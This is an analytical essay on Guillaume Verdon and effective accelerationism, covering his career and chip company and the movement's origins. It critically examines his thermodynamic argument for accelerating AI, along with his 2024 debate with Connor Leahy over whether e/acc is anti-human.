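# Guillaume Verdon, effective accelerationism and the charge that it is anti-human

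## Who Guillaume Verdon is and how e/acc began

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its followers believe that people should speed up technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, and that attempts to slow it down do more harm than good. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who runs a chip company and who posted anonymously as Beff Jezos until December 2023.

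Verdon bases the case for acceleration on thermodynamics, the physics of heat, energy and disorder, and he has written that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life. Critics have called the movement anti-human for that reason. Verdon replies that growth is how people prosper and survive. The dispute is hard to judge partly because Verdon became known through memes, and it is unclear how literally to take him.

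### From black holes to chips

Verdon studied mathematics and physics at McGill University in Montreal, then moved to the University of Waterloo in Ontario, where he finished a master's thesis in 2017 and went on to doctoral research. He had wanted to find a few equations that describe the whole universe. In a December 2023 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he described a crisis of faith in that project. He decided that physicists would get further by building machines that could do some of the understanding for them. He then turned to quantum machine learning, the use of quantum computers to run learning algorithms, which researchers hope can represent quantum systems that ordinary computers represent badly. At Google he was a main contributor to TensorFlow Quantum, a software library for this work, and he later joined X, the research lab of Google's parent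 company, Alphabet.

After about eight years he changed direction again. Quantum mechanics governs the very small and gravity shapes the cosmos, but proteins, cells and people exist at scales in between, where everything fluctuates with heat. He came to think that the most important theory at those scales is the thermodynamics of systems that keep taking in energy and so never settle into equilibrium. This led to two projects at around the same time, a company and the ideas that became e/acc, and he told Fridman that they had influenced each other. The physics in his ethics therefore comes from his day job. He also sells hardware to the industry whose growth he defends. Readers may want to keep both facts in mind, though neither determines whether his argument is good.

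Verdon founded the company, Extropic, in 2022 with Trevor McCourt, another former Alphabet researcher. Data Center Dynamics reported a first funding round of $14.1 million. A conventional processor uses energy to hold each bit firmly at 0 or 1. Extropic's basic circuit, the "pbit" or probabilistic bit, lets the thermal noise in ordinary transistors flip it back and forth, while the programmer sets how likely each value is and how strongly neighbouring pbits influence one another. The chip then produces random patterns with the frequencies the programmer specified. Generative AI also works by drawing samples from a probability distribution, so Verdon is betting that a chip built to sample can run it on far less power.

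As of late 2026 that is still mostly a bet. Extropic reported in *From One to One Billion* (2026) that it had shipped dozens of desktop test machines and sent off the finished design of its first large chip, the Z1, which has 269,568 pbits and draws less than a watt. Customers get early access in 2027. The company estimates energy savings over graphics processors of up to 10,000 times for the right workloads. For models resembling the transformers behind today's chatbots, its estimate in *Z1T* (2026), published in September, is a little over 100 times.

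In July 2026 the US Department of Commerce (2026) announced plans to give Extropic up to $75 million for research and development in return for a minority stake. The letter of intent is not binding, as Extropic (2026) noted, and the money depends on further negotiation and on the company meeting milestones.

### The two posts of 2022

Verdon dates the impulse behind e/acc to late 2021 and early 2022, when he saw pessimism about technology spreading online and thought it was self-fulfilling. In a 2023 conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, transcribed as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, he described gifted friends who had read so much about AI catastrophe that they became depressed, and said he had heard of some who killed themselves. He wanted to promote an optimism that would spread just as easily.

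A handful of pseudonymous Twitter users, including Beff Jezos and "bayeslord", talked in the site's live audio rooms at three or four in the morning, to perhaps ten or twenty listeners. Verdon recalled that they bonded over mocking effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The name e/acc was a joke at the movement's expense, and Verdon credits it to another member of the group, @zestular, also known as "swarthy".

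The mockery had a serious worry behind it, which bayeslord traced to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that civilisation may be fragile enough for some invention to destroy it. In what he admitted was a heavy paraphrase, bayeslord said Bostrom's remedy was worldwide surveillance, predictive policing and a world government. People who thought this way were gaining money and influence over AI policy, and bayeslord did not want to live in a panopticon. The founders expressed a fear of concentrated control in nearly everything they wrote, but readers who know e/acc only through the remarks about machines replacing people can easily miss it.

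The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, an older family of ideas that the British philosopher Nick Land did most to shape. It treats capitalism and technology as a single process with its own momentum that should be intensified and never restrained. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land compared the situation to a brake failure, in which events move too fast for any institution to make decisions about them. The e/acc founders took from Land the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, and they credited him. They also kept the "technocapital singularity", the imagined end point of technology and markets driving each other on, but dropped most of his pessimism.

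Two texts set out these ideas. The first, a numbered list interspersed with tweets, appeared in swarthy's email newsletter on 31 May 2022, and Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* preserves much of it. Four accounts shared the credit for the new philosophy: swarthy, Beff Jezos, bayeslord and @creatine_cycle. The list begins by stating that humanity's overarching goal is to preserve "the light of consciousness". It also claims that technology and markets are gaining power and that nobody can stop them, yet a later item insists, in capitals, that humans have agency now. These claims seem hard to reconcile, since a process nobody can stop shouldn't need a movement to help it. The closest the list comes to an answer is that whoever reaches powerful AI first will have enormous say over the future of consciousness.

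The second text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, is the one critics quote. Verdon and bayeslord posted it on 10 July 2022. It sets out the movement's argument from physics, which runs from the origin of life through evolution and markets to a duty to accelerate. Verdon calls it the manifesto, but he and bayeslord introduced it as quickly assembled notes from their conversations. The closest thing e/acc has to a founding document is therefore a list of compressed bullet points by two people, only one of whom has been publicly identified. It does separate their views on the most contentious matter. Where the two call themselves post-humanists, who expect intelligence to move beyond the biological human form, they specify "parts of e/acc" and give Beff as the example.

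### Beff Jezos loses his cover

On 1 December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Verdon. Its reporters had matched details Jezos let slip about his life with Verdon's biography. They also had a forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver compare Verdon's voice in recorded talks with Jezos's voice in Twitter audio rooms. The comparison gave a figure of 2,954,870.

A number of this kind is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the measured similarity would be if one man made both recordings than if two different people did. The odds that Verdon is Jezos also depend on how strong a suspect he was beforehand. If the speaker could have been any of eight billion people, a ratio of three million would still leave odds of about 2,700 to 1 against Verdon. If biography had already narrowed the field to a thousand, the same ratio would put the odds at nearly 3,000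 to 1 in his favour. The identification therefore depended heavily on the matching biographical details. Verdon confirmed that he is Jezos.

Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the Forbes reporters had gone through company filings and his private Facebook account and had contacted his investors, and that he admitted who he was because "they had me cornered". Forbes said the article was in the public interest, which Verdon took to mean that he had just passed 50,000 followers. He argued that a rule of exposing anyone who reaches a certain audience gives the powerful a way to silence critics. Pirate Wires (2023), a technology outlet sympathetic to him, reported the next day that the Forbes journalist had cleared the decision with her editors, and said he had given his interview under extreme emotional duress. Fortune (2023) reported that by the end of the month he was speaking openly under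 his own name.

Verdon has given several reasons for hiding his identity. Employees at X could not discuss their work even with other Google staff, and secrecy had become a habit. He also wanted people to judge his ideas without reference to his job or achievements. He dwells most on how posting under his own name had narrowed his thinking. He found that he had stopped considering ideas he could not express, and anonymity let him explore them.

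According to Studio Dirt, Verdon explained the tone by telling Forbes that he is "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of the Jezos persona is what the algorithms amplify. He has also called e/acc a weapon of "memetic warfare" on the side of positivity, which amounts to saying that he wrote for effect.

If he exaggerated to get noticed, a shocking tweet is weak evidence of what he believes, but if the pseudonym freed him to think and say what he could not as Guillaume Verdon, the tweets may be more candid than his interviews. Each is probably true of some posts, but it is hard to tell from outside which ones. It is safest to put little weight on any single provocation from Jezos and a good deal on positions that appear both in the 2022 notes and in what Verdon has said at length under his own name. Where the notes and those statements differ, he may have changed his mind, or he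 may be choosing his words for a wider audience.

### Who took up the label

By 2023 e/acc had spread well beyond the late-night audio rooms. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists people e/acc attracted, including Marc Andreessen; Garry Tan, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator; the co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official. Some added "e/acc" to their online names.

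They endorsed something milder than the notes. Andreessen told the founders that he was unsure whether he counted as a full effective accelerationist. He argued that fifty years of stagnation had cost people an enormous amount of welfare and turned politics into a fight over a fixed pie, so the world needed more growth. When he asked if that was e/acc, Verdon replied, "Nailed it," though Andreessen had not mentioned thermodynamics or minds made of silicon. In a tweet reproduced in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Tan described himself as a moderate Democrat and said the movement cared deeply about "human abundance". Xenogothic, a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, found this very funny and said that many of that scene's veterans had seen e/acc from the start as accelerationism for centrists.

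Others got a very different impression of e/acc. In October 2022 one Twitter user reported meeting a supporter who said the point was to let the robots win, murder us and explore the galaxy without us. Either of them may have been joking. Still, the label covered investors who wanted cheaper energy and faster medicine and, at least by repute, people who looked forward to human extinction. A fair judgement of Verdon can't rely on either Tan's reassurances or that supporter's enthusiasm.

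In April 2026 an online obituary called the movement mostly dead because hardly anyone mentioned it any more on Twitter or the popular technology podcasts. It argued that once everybody agreed that AI mattered, saying so no longer set anyone apart. Verdon's view in 2026 is that e/acc won. Both claims could be true, since a programme can succeed after people stop using its label. Several technology executives welcomed the 2024 US election result as a chance to cut regulation, and at least one, the Zynga founder Mark Pincus, invoked e/acc by name. How much credit the movement deserves is much less clear, because investors had many other reasons to want fewer rules.

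Verdon's position on the state's role in AI has shifted. In 2023 he told Fridman, "I just want separation of AI and state." In 2026 he thanked the Trump administration for a planned grant that would make the state a shareholder in his company. He could fairly answer that he had warned against a cartel of large AI companies and regulators, and that a minority stake in a small chipmaker is very different.

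### Four meanings of "anti-human"

The charge against Verdon is really several charges, and people on both sides slide between them. "Anti-human" can mean any of the following.

- Wanting humans gone. The writer of Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argued that, if one takes human-level AI seriously, e/acc's aim amounts to speeding up "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines".
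- Not minding if humans go. Someone of this view could hear that machines will outlive the last person and see no loss, so long as something conscious carries on.
- Giving humans no special moral weight. The usual exhibit is the line in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that disclaims any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning the living tissue that human minds run on.
- Backing policies that endanger humans. Critics have in mind Verdon's preference for leaving AI safety to markets and legal liability, with no heavy regulation.

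A person can hold one of these without the others. A philosopher who thinks a silicon mind would matter as much as a human one may still be horrified at the prospect of human extinction, just as most people would be horrified at the death of a nation they gave no special weight. Someone devoted to human welfare can misjudge the risks and back a policy that gets people killed. Verdon's words are good evidence of what he wants and values, but whether his policies endanger anyone depends mostly on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

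## The argument from thermodynamics to growing intelligence

Verdon's reasons for expecting intelligence to outgrow the human body start with physics. Put in order, the descriptive part of the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* runs like this:

1. Life began through dissipative adaptation, a process in which matter that keeps receiving energy rearranges itself so that it can use the energy to preserve and copy itself. Verdon and bayeslord take this idea from the physicist Jeremy England, who developed it at MIT.
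2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy.
3. Many copies of a living thing burn more free energy than one does, so replication and evolution are special cases of the same tendency.
4. Intelligence is a faster version of it. Evolution adapts a species over generations, while an intelligent animal can spot a pattern and find food the same day. Beyond a certain scale, intelligence becomes conscious.
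5. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. They compete for resources, and markets steer resources towards the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
6. Greater intelligence helps all of these organisms capture energy. Nothing in the argument depends on living cells, and most free energy lies far from Earth, so the future favours greater intelligence on whatever material can support it.

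Verdon and bayeslord also say that people should help the process along. This is a separate claim about value, but they describe helping as following the "will of the universe", so the claim depends on their account of the process being right.

Verdon is right that living things are unusually good at burning energy. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, which per kilogram is several thousand times the output of the Sun. But a lit match gives off even more heat per kilogram, so high heat output alone doesn't show that something will dominate the future. The argument needs a law that makes a future more likely because it produces more heat.

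### England's minimum price for a copy

The word "exponentially" comes from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming some tiny event in a warm liquid and then running the film backwards. The laws of motion allow both versions, but one is likelier:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy that the event adds to its surroundings. It equals the heat released divided by the temperature, in units of Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy at the scale of molecules. If an outside force is pushing on the system, the reverse event must also run that force backwards. An event that adds 10 units is about 22,000 times more likely than its reverse. The exponential preference is therefore only between an event and its own reverse. For example, a plate is far more likely to smash than to reassemble, but we can't infer from this whether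 a cook will smash it or wash it.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves, such as bacteria. He published a revised version in 2013, whose main result Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, sets out and re-examines. Suppose a replicator makes copies at a rate g, and a copy falls back into the exact ingredients it came from at a much lower rate δ. Over a short time t, the chance of a new copy is gt and the chance of a reversal is δt, so the ratio between them is g/δ. Averaging Crooks's relation over all the microscopic ways in which copying can happen then gives a minimum for the total entropy produced per copy:

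ΔS(total) ≥ ln(g/δ)

If copying is a million times faster than reversal, the minimum is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 units. That is very little, since a cell dissipates about 20 units when it splits a single molecule of ATP, its main fuel, according to Kolchinsky's *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024).

The inequality sets a minimum dissipation for a given g and δ, but it doesn't show that dissipating more produces more growth. A replicator that produces 14 units of entropy per copy and one that produces 14 billion can have the same g and δ, and both satisfy the inequality. It doesn't imply that the more dissipative one will become more common. Rearranged, the inequality becomes g ≤ δe^ΔS, so extra dissipation raises the upper limit on growth exponentially, but a replicator may grow more slowly than the limit allows. Ruelle carefully writes that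 the replicator that dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow faster".

England's own examples fit the post badly. He admired the gut bacterium *E. coli* for how little heat it wastes. In the 2012 version its heat output was less than three times the minimum, and the 2013 figures that Kolchinsky quotes put the ratio nearer five. He also used his bound to show that a reaction able to drive the copying of RNA could not copy DNA at the same speed. A self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, so copying it that fast would have to release at least 16. The more durable a molecule is, the more heat its rapid copying must release, and England thought this might bear on why RNA came before DNA.

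Even this bound may be weaker than it looks. Kolchinsky argues that no replicator can have both a fixed growth rate per copy and a fixed rate of exact reversal per copy. If one copy plus raw material makes two copies, the exact reverse requires two copies to meet, which happens more often per copy as the population grows. Extending England's inequality to a population of n gives a minimum of ln(g/δ) + ln(n). In the example above, a trillion replicators would raise the minimum from 13.8 to about 41, and it would rise without limit as the population grew, although making a real copy produces a finite amount of entropy.

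Most replicators die by breaking down into waste, which is a different reaction from copying in reverse. For the ordinary death rate of *E. coli*, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units, while a dividing cell produces around 330 billion. Kolchinsky accepts the general physics but objects to this use of it. Ruelle also found the physical basis serious and thought the biological discussion deserved further scrutiny.

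The bound doesn't make evolution a special case of burning energy, either. It describes replicators that multiply exponentially in a closed system, and *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) points out that such replicators don't undergo selection. The slower ones keep growing too, as long as there is room for all of them.

### When dissipation does make an outcome likelier

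Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, offer Verdon better support, because they do compare two different futures. They consider a large number of particles that exchange heat with their surroundings while an outside force pushes on them. Four differences between two possible outcomes, added together, give the logarithm of how much likelier one is than the other:

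- Internal entropy. An outcome is likelier if the particles can produce it in more ways.
- Accessibility. An outcome is likelier if fewer high energy barriers separate it from the starting point.
- Average dissipation. An outcome is likelier if the system releases more heat on the way to it.
- Fluctuations in dissipation. An outcome is less likely if the amount of heat varies a lot from one route to another.

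If two outcomes match on everything except average dissipation, the one that dissipates more is exponentially more likely. In the paper's toy example, a particle sits in the middle of a row of three states, with equal barriers on either side. A force makes the energy of the left-hand state and its barrier rise and fall together. At the moment that most favors a hop to the left, that hop releases heat and is more likely than a hop to the right by a factor of e raised to the extra dissipation. Verdon could fairly cite this as an example of his claim.

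However, Perunov and colleagues had to tune the example so that the particle was equally likely to return from either side. In another of their examples, average dissipation stays at zero while the fluctuations grow, and the hop becomes rarer. They state that maximising average dissipation alone doesn't predict the likely outcome. They are also describing heat released while a structure forms. A structure could be shaped by that process without going on to consume ever more energy, which the post assumes it will do.

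England wrote in 2015 that dissipative adaptation "should seem like too simple an idea to be true", and that reality was more complicated than his account. A reader quotes the passage in a comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong essay about e/acc's use of his work. England doesn't appear to have commented publicly on e/acc. More than a decade after he proposed dissipative adaptation, physicists still call it a hypothesis, as in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026).

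Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, found cases that count against Verdon's argument. They modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells. As they raised its fuel supply from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation kept rising, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. Their model of a biological clock also kept less regular time at some higher rates of dissipation.

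The general reason is that a driven system's behaviour depends on both how much entropy it produces and how easily it can move between states. *Frenesy* (2019) explains that changing only how easily the system moves between two states, equally in both directions, can reverse which state is more common. *Dissipation-driven selection under finite diffusion* (2021) describes chemical systems with uneven temperatures in which fast-dissipating states do become more common, though this can reverse when molecules diffuse at a different speed.

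The LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives more concrete examples. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. The totals aren't identical, because plants change how much light the ground reflects, but the tree mostly just uses the energy before it becomes heat. Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, so it absorbs and gives off roughly as much solar energy, even though it has no life. The theory also requires an outside source of energy, which the universe as a whole lacks as far as anyone knows.

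Step 2 is therefore true under special conditions, but unsupported as a law about the future of the universe. Whether a planet produces life, or life produces intelligence, depends on chemical and biological details that the thermodynamics does not specify.

### Markets and Fisher's theorem

Treating firms and states as organisms takes the argument even further from England's equations, which describe particles. Firms adapt because people copy, invest and quit. Firms also compete for profit, and often win by using less energy, as Extropic hopes to. Verdon could answer that if computing were cheaper, people would do so much more of it that total energy use would rise. That may well happen, but it would depend on demand, and no theorem in thermodynamics guarantees it.

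Verdon and bayeslord defend markets with a theorem from genetics. In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In modern terms, the theorem is that natural selection raises a population's average fitness, or success in reproducing, at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. Additive variance is the variation due to genes whose effects simply add up, which offspring reliably inherit. In their post, Verdon and bayeslord leave out the part about genes, apply the theorem to any collection of organisms, including meta-organisms, and conclude that regulation slows progress by suppressing variance.

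The arithmetic does carry over to a simple economy. Suppose half an industry grows at 2% a year and half at 4%. Average growth is 3%, and it rises by 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster firms gain share. If the two halves grow at 0% and 6% instead, average growth still starts at 3%, but the variance is nine times as large, so the average rises nine times as fast.

But "fitness" in this example is only growth, and a firm that grows by dumping waste in a river counts as fit. Variety that has no lasting effect on growth doesn't speed up the improvement, so the theorem doesn't support the post's call for variance "in all variables". Adding a few disastrous firms would also raise the variance and speed up the improvement, mostly because the average would start lower.

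In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu suggested, as an objection to Verdon, that people who fear AI would take as much variance as they could get, provided the risk of things going very badly for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that nobody can make that trade, because disruptive innovations are extreme events too.

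He has a point, since drug regulators delay some good medicines along with the harmful ones. But how much good a given rule would prevent is a practical question that can't be settled with Fisher's theorem. The theorem describes a population in which the failures shrink and the successes carry on. It gives no reason to worry less about a failure that destroys everyone at once, which is the kind Verdon's opponents fear.

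The post makes a better argument against central control that doesn't rely on genetics. Officials see only part of what is happening, information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and one corrupt person at the top can spoil the whole system. Economists such as Friedrich Hayek had already made similar arguments against planned economies. These arguments are strong against central planning of an economy but weaker against a safety rule for a particular product.

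### Would unconscious machines lose?

A future full of intelligence might still contain no consciousness. Verdon and bayeslord reply that we need not worry about "zombie" intelligences, because these would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. They give no calculation to support this, and none of England's four terms refers to consciousness.

The claim also fits poorly with step 4. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly as a conscious one does but feels nothing. If enough intelligence always brings consciousness, highly intelligent zombies can't exist, so conscious beings have none to compete with. If high intelligence can exist without consciousness, someone has to show what consciousness adds. A zombie would find the same food and burn the same energy as a conscious being, so it would have no disadvantage.

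Verdon could mean something looser, that consciousness helps a mind do things that an unconscious mind does badly or less efficiently. This is possible, since evolution produced conscious animals, perhaps because consciousness was useful to them. But a machine may not need consciousness to do the same things. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades, and few people think the programs feel anything.

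The neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose work Verdon now draws on, doubts that today's computers can be conscious. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why Intelligence Can't Get Too Large* (2025), he suggested that consciousness might need a machine whose physical body and mind are inseparable. If he is right, ordinary computers could become very intelligent without experiencing anything, and the post gives no reason to think they would lose.

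### The Kardashev scale

Verdon measures the growth of civilisation on a scale that began with the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 ranked civilisations by the power they command. Carl Sagan later made the ranking continuous:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, whose logarithm is 13.3, so K is about 0.73. On Manifold, Hsu imagined aliens returning to find people capturing half the Sun's energy, and asked if that was the sort of thing e/acc wants. Verdon said, "Yeah, totally." Half the Sun's output is about 1.9 × 10²⁶ watts, which gives a K of 2.03.

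A rise of 1.3 points on the Kardashev scale means using nearly ten trillion times as much power. If energy use grew by 3% a year, that would take about a thousand years. A civilisation that learned to do everything it does now with a tenth of the power would drop by 0.1 points, so the scale is a poor guide to how intelligent a civilisation is, whether or not climbing it is a good goal.

### From dissipation to persistence

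In the same interview, Verdon restated his argument from physics with less emphasis on producing entropy. He argued that systems adapt to persist. In his account, they have to predict a complicated world to persist in it, so they become more complex and intelligent, and they capture free energy to power this. He said he wants to maximise the "coherence time" of civilisation, or how long it can maintain itself.

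This is an improvement, because a forest fire, which dissipates a great deal of energy but soon burns out, no longer looks like a success. But persistence doesn't require growth. Bacterial spores can survive for many years while doing almost nothing. Verdon replies that the environment keeps changing, so anything static eventually dies. That is plausible over long periods, but how fast a system needs to change depends on how fast its surroundings do. He also concedes that a system loses its connection to what it was if it changes very quickly.

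Verdon cites Friston's free energy principle for the link between persistence and prediction. Big Biology (2021) summarises the principle as the idea that any system that keeps itself in existence must make inferences about its environment and adjust its internal model to resist entropy. Friston's free energy is a different quantity from the one in thermodynamics. Thermodynamic free energy, in the simplest case F = E − TS (energy minus temperature times entropy), is an amount of energy in joules. Friston's is a number calculated from probabilities, an upper limit on how surprising a system's inputs are given its model of the world. The MIT Press Podcast's *A Drive to Survive* (2026) explains that minimising it essentially means avoiding inputs that conflict with what the system expects.

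Verdon wants civilisation to capture as much of one kind of free energy as it can, while Friston's systems keep the other kind as low as they can. The two may go together, since an animal that predicts where food will be gets more to eat. But an animal can also avoid surprises by staying in its burrow, without getting more to eat. Researchers had looked for connections before Verdon did. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020), for example, came from a researcher whom Friston had hosted in London.

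Friston's views on size also make him an awkward ally for Verdon, who treats a whole civilisation as an intelligent organism and expects it to spread across the galaxy. Friston told Machine Learning Street Talk that intelligence may exist only in a middle range of scales and doesn't seem to occur in things as large as planets or solar systems.

Verdon said on Manifold that he had teamed up with people from Friston's lab and hoped to publish his ideas in peer-reviewed papers. To repair the argument, those papers would have to prove that a system that keeps its surprises low must also capture more and more energy. In the interview, he said the two are correlated but gave no derivation.

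## From physics to value: the 2024 debate with Connor Leahy

Even if Verdon's physics were right, and futures in which civilisations capture more and more energy were more likely, we would only know what tends to happen. E/acc also holds that people should help it happen. That claim needs a separate reason, because nobody wants to help with everything that tends to happen. Iron rusts and bodies wear out in accordance with thermodynamics, but shipyards paint hulls to slow the rust and doctors treat the old.

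The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the problem in 1740. He noticed that writers on morals would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be. To establish a duty, an argument needs a premise about what is good, or about what somebody wants, as well as facts. For example, the fact that a drug will cure you is a reason to take it only if being well is worth having.

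In the 2022 notes, Verdon and bayeslord bridge this gap with the phrase "will of the universe". People can respect or defy a will, but physics contains only tendencies, which no one is obliged to follow. If people can push events either way, they still need a reason to choose one direction.

Verdon offered two better answers on Manifold in 2026. One is his slogan "accelerate or die". He argued that people who build useful technology are more likely to pass on their genes and ideas, while those who retreat to a bunker gradually disappear. So anyone who wants a family, a company or a clan to last should embrace technology. Hume would not object to this argument, because it starts from something the listener already wants. But it works only if Verdon's forecast is right. His opponents want to survive too, and they think that rushing to build superhuman AI is likely to get them killed.

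His other answer was that progress will continue whatever anyone does, but that people can still avoid causing "unnecessary suffering on the way there". This explains why a movement might matter even if the outcome is fixed. But in the same reply he had said that suffering, from the standpoint of physics, is "not even an objective thing". If so, his reason for wanting to avoid it has to come from somewhere other than physics.

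### Which technologies to ban

Connor Leahy had raised these objections with Verdon two years earlier. Leahy is a German-American AI researcher who co-founded EleutherAI, a group known for releasing language models that anyone can download. He then founded the AI safety company Conjecture, which he led until 2026. He is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI, according to Modern CTO. They argued for about three hours in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), which came out as a podcast on 3 February, two months after Verdon lost his anonymity.

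Verdon and Leahy began by debating whether any technology should be banned. Verdon granted that some might be, according to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, running notes by a listener who thought Leahy argued badly. This concession matters because, if some bans are acceptable, "accelerate" is a rule with exceptions, and Verdon needs a way to identify them.

The next topic, leaded gasoline, is a hard case for anyone who trusts markets to choose among technologies. Oil companies began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s because it stopped engines from knocking, which let car makers build more powerful ones. The lead also damaged children's brains. Most of the harm fell on people who had no say in the sale, so refiners and drivers had little reason to stop, and governments had to force them to. Algeria, the last country selling leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

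Verdon can condemn leaded petrol without giving up his theory. A population with damaged brains invents less, so over a century it will probably capture less energy. But in that case, regulating lead was good for growth. The explanation also seems to miss what was wrong with the lead. If it had harmed only retired people, painfully, and had no effect on what anyone produced or discovered, a measure based on energy would show no loss, yet most people would still want the lead gone.

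### A machine that destroys the universe

Leahy also used the example of false vacuum collapse. Some physicists think that empty space may be a "false vacuum", meaning that it is not in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a bubble of lower-energy space could in principle form and spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. The debate turned to a method for causing this after about half an hour, and Leahy came back to it an hour later. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* reports that Leahy said e/acc evidently wasn't about maximising entropy. Verdon said it was about maximising free energy, and Leahy asked whether e/acc should therefore want to collapse the false vacuum.

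The listener thought this was outrageous bad faith, and complained that Leahy's whole strategy was to make Verdon state his ultimate goal and then take his words to an absurd extreme. In ordinary conversation that would be a fair complaint, because someone who says they value honesty hasn't promised to tell a murderer where the victim is hiding.

Verdon's case is different because he says his goal comes from physics. Crooks's relation between entropy and likelihood has no term for reasonable exceptions, so if the goal comes from this formula, it is fair to ask about the most extreme case.

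The best answer available to Verdon is that nobody could put the collapse of the vacuum to work, because the civilisation that caused it would be gone. This rescues the goal but undermines its derivation. If the goal is to turn free energy into entropy as fast as possible, Crooks's relation at least contains the right quantity, but the collapse might be a triumph. If the goal is to keep a civilisation supplied with usable energy for a long time, the collapse is a disaster, but Crooks's relation doesn't support that goal, and so far nobody has shown how to reconcile the two.

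Nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty without the exotic physics. The largest bomb ever tested released about as much energy in an instant as humanity now uses in three hours. Yet Verdon told Manifold that nuclear weapons are purely destructive and have no utility, and that he detests comparisons between them and AI. Most people would agree with him about the weapons, but his judgement depends on a moral idea of "utility" that he did not derive from measuring energy.

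### How much risk to accept

The debate moved from the false vacuum to dangerous aliens, and then to how much risk each man would tolerate. A threat from outside is a natural argument for acceleration, since a civilisation that stands still may lack the means to defend itself. On Manifold, Verdon made this argument by imagining two Earths, one that keeps accelerating and one where a world government halts progress. In his example, only the accelerating Earth can deflect an asteroid when one eventually comes.

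An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in any given century is about one in a million. A century's delay would be worth that risk if it cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than one in a million, leaving aside the other harms of waiting. Those harms could be very large, because people would go on dying of diseases that better technology might have cured. Verdon's real fear also seems to be a permanent freeze. The asteroid risk is a good reason to avoid that, but a very weak reason to avoid a delay of a few years.

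### Growth and value

The two men then spent more than twenty minutes on whether growth is the same as value and whether facts can settle what people ought to do. One critic, who shares many of Leahy's fears about AI, took timestamped notes and heard Verdon briefly admit that growth and free energy are not his only ultimate values.

The critic is partisan, and a brief remark in a three-hour argument may have been less precise than it sounded. But the remark does fit how Verdon talks elsewhere. He says that people on the accelerating Earth live very long, high-quality lives and could put less strain on the planet by moving much of their computing into orbit.

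The same critic complained that Verdon kept switching between reasonable claims and much stronger ones. For example, most economists would accept that growth usually makes people better off. But that is a claim about human welfare, and the evidence for it doesn't support the claim that growth is what we mean by "better", which is about the nature of goodness. A listener can agree with nearly everything Verdon says about prosperity without noticing which of the two claims he is defending.

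If the concession was sincere, it weakens his theory but helps him against the charge of being anti-human, because only a person whose sole ultimate value is growth has to prefer a richer world without people to a poorer one with them.

### Publishing the plans for a fighter jet

Later Leahy asked whether the designs for the F-16, an American fighter jet, should be open source, meaning free for anyone to copy. According to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, he pressed Verdon repeatedly for an answer, explained that he was only probing Verdon's intuition, and then immediately asked whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open source. The author found this exasperating, but the questions are connected, because someone who would keep the blueprints secret has to explain why it is all right to publish an AI that can produce them.

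There are good reasons to treat some designs differently from some AI models. Blueprints don't build an aircraft, and a country without precision factories and a supply of jet engines could do little with them. An AI that can design a fighter can presumably also design water pumps and ambulances, so restricting access to it would block many more useful things than restricting access to one set of plans. But these reasons depend on what a particular model makes easy, and for whom. Leahy had helped found an open-source AI group, so his worry was not a general dislike of sharing software.

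The debate then turned to whether technology favours attackers or defenders. Verdon told Manifold that the cure for a harmful use of AI is a better AI that strengthens whatever is under attack, such as a computer network or a human body. He called the contest a game of cat and mouse.

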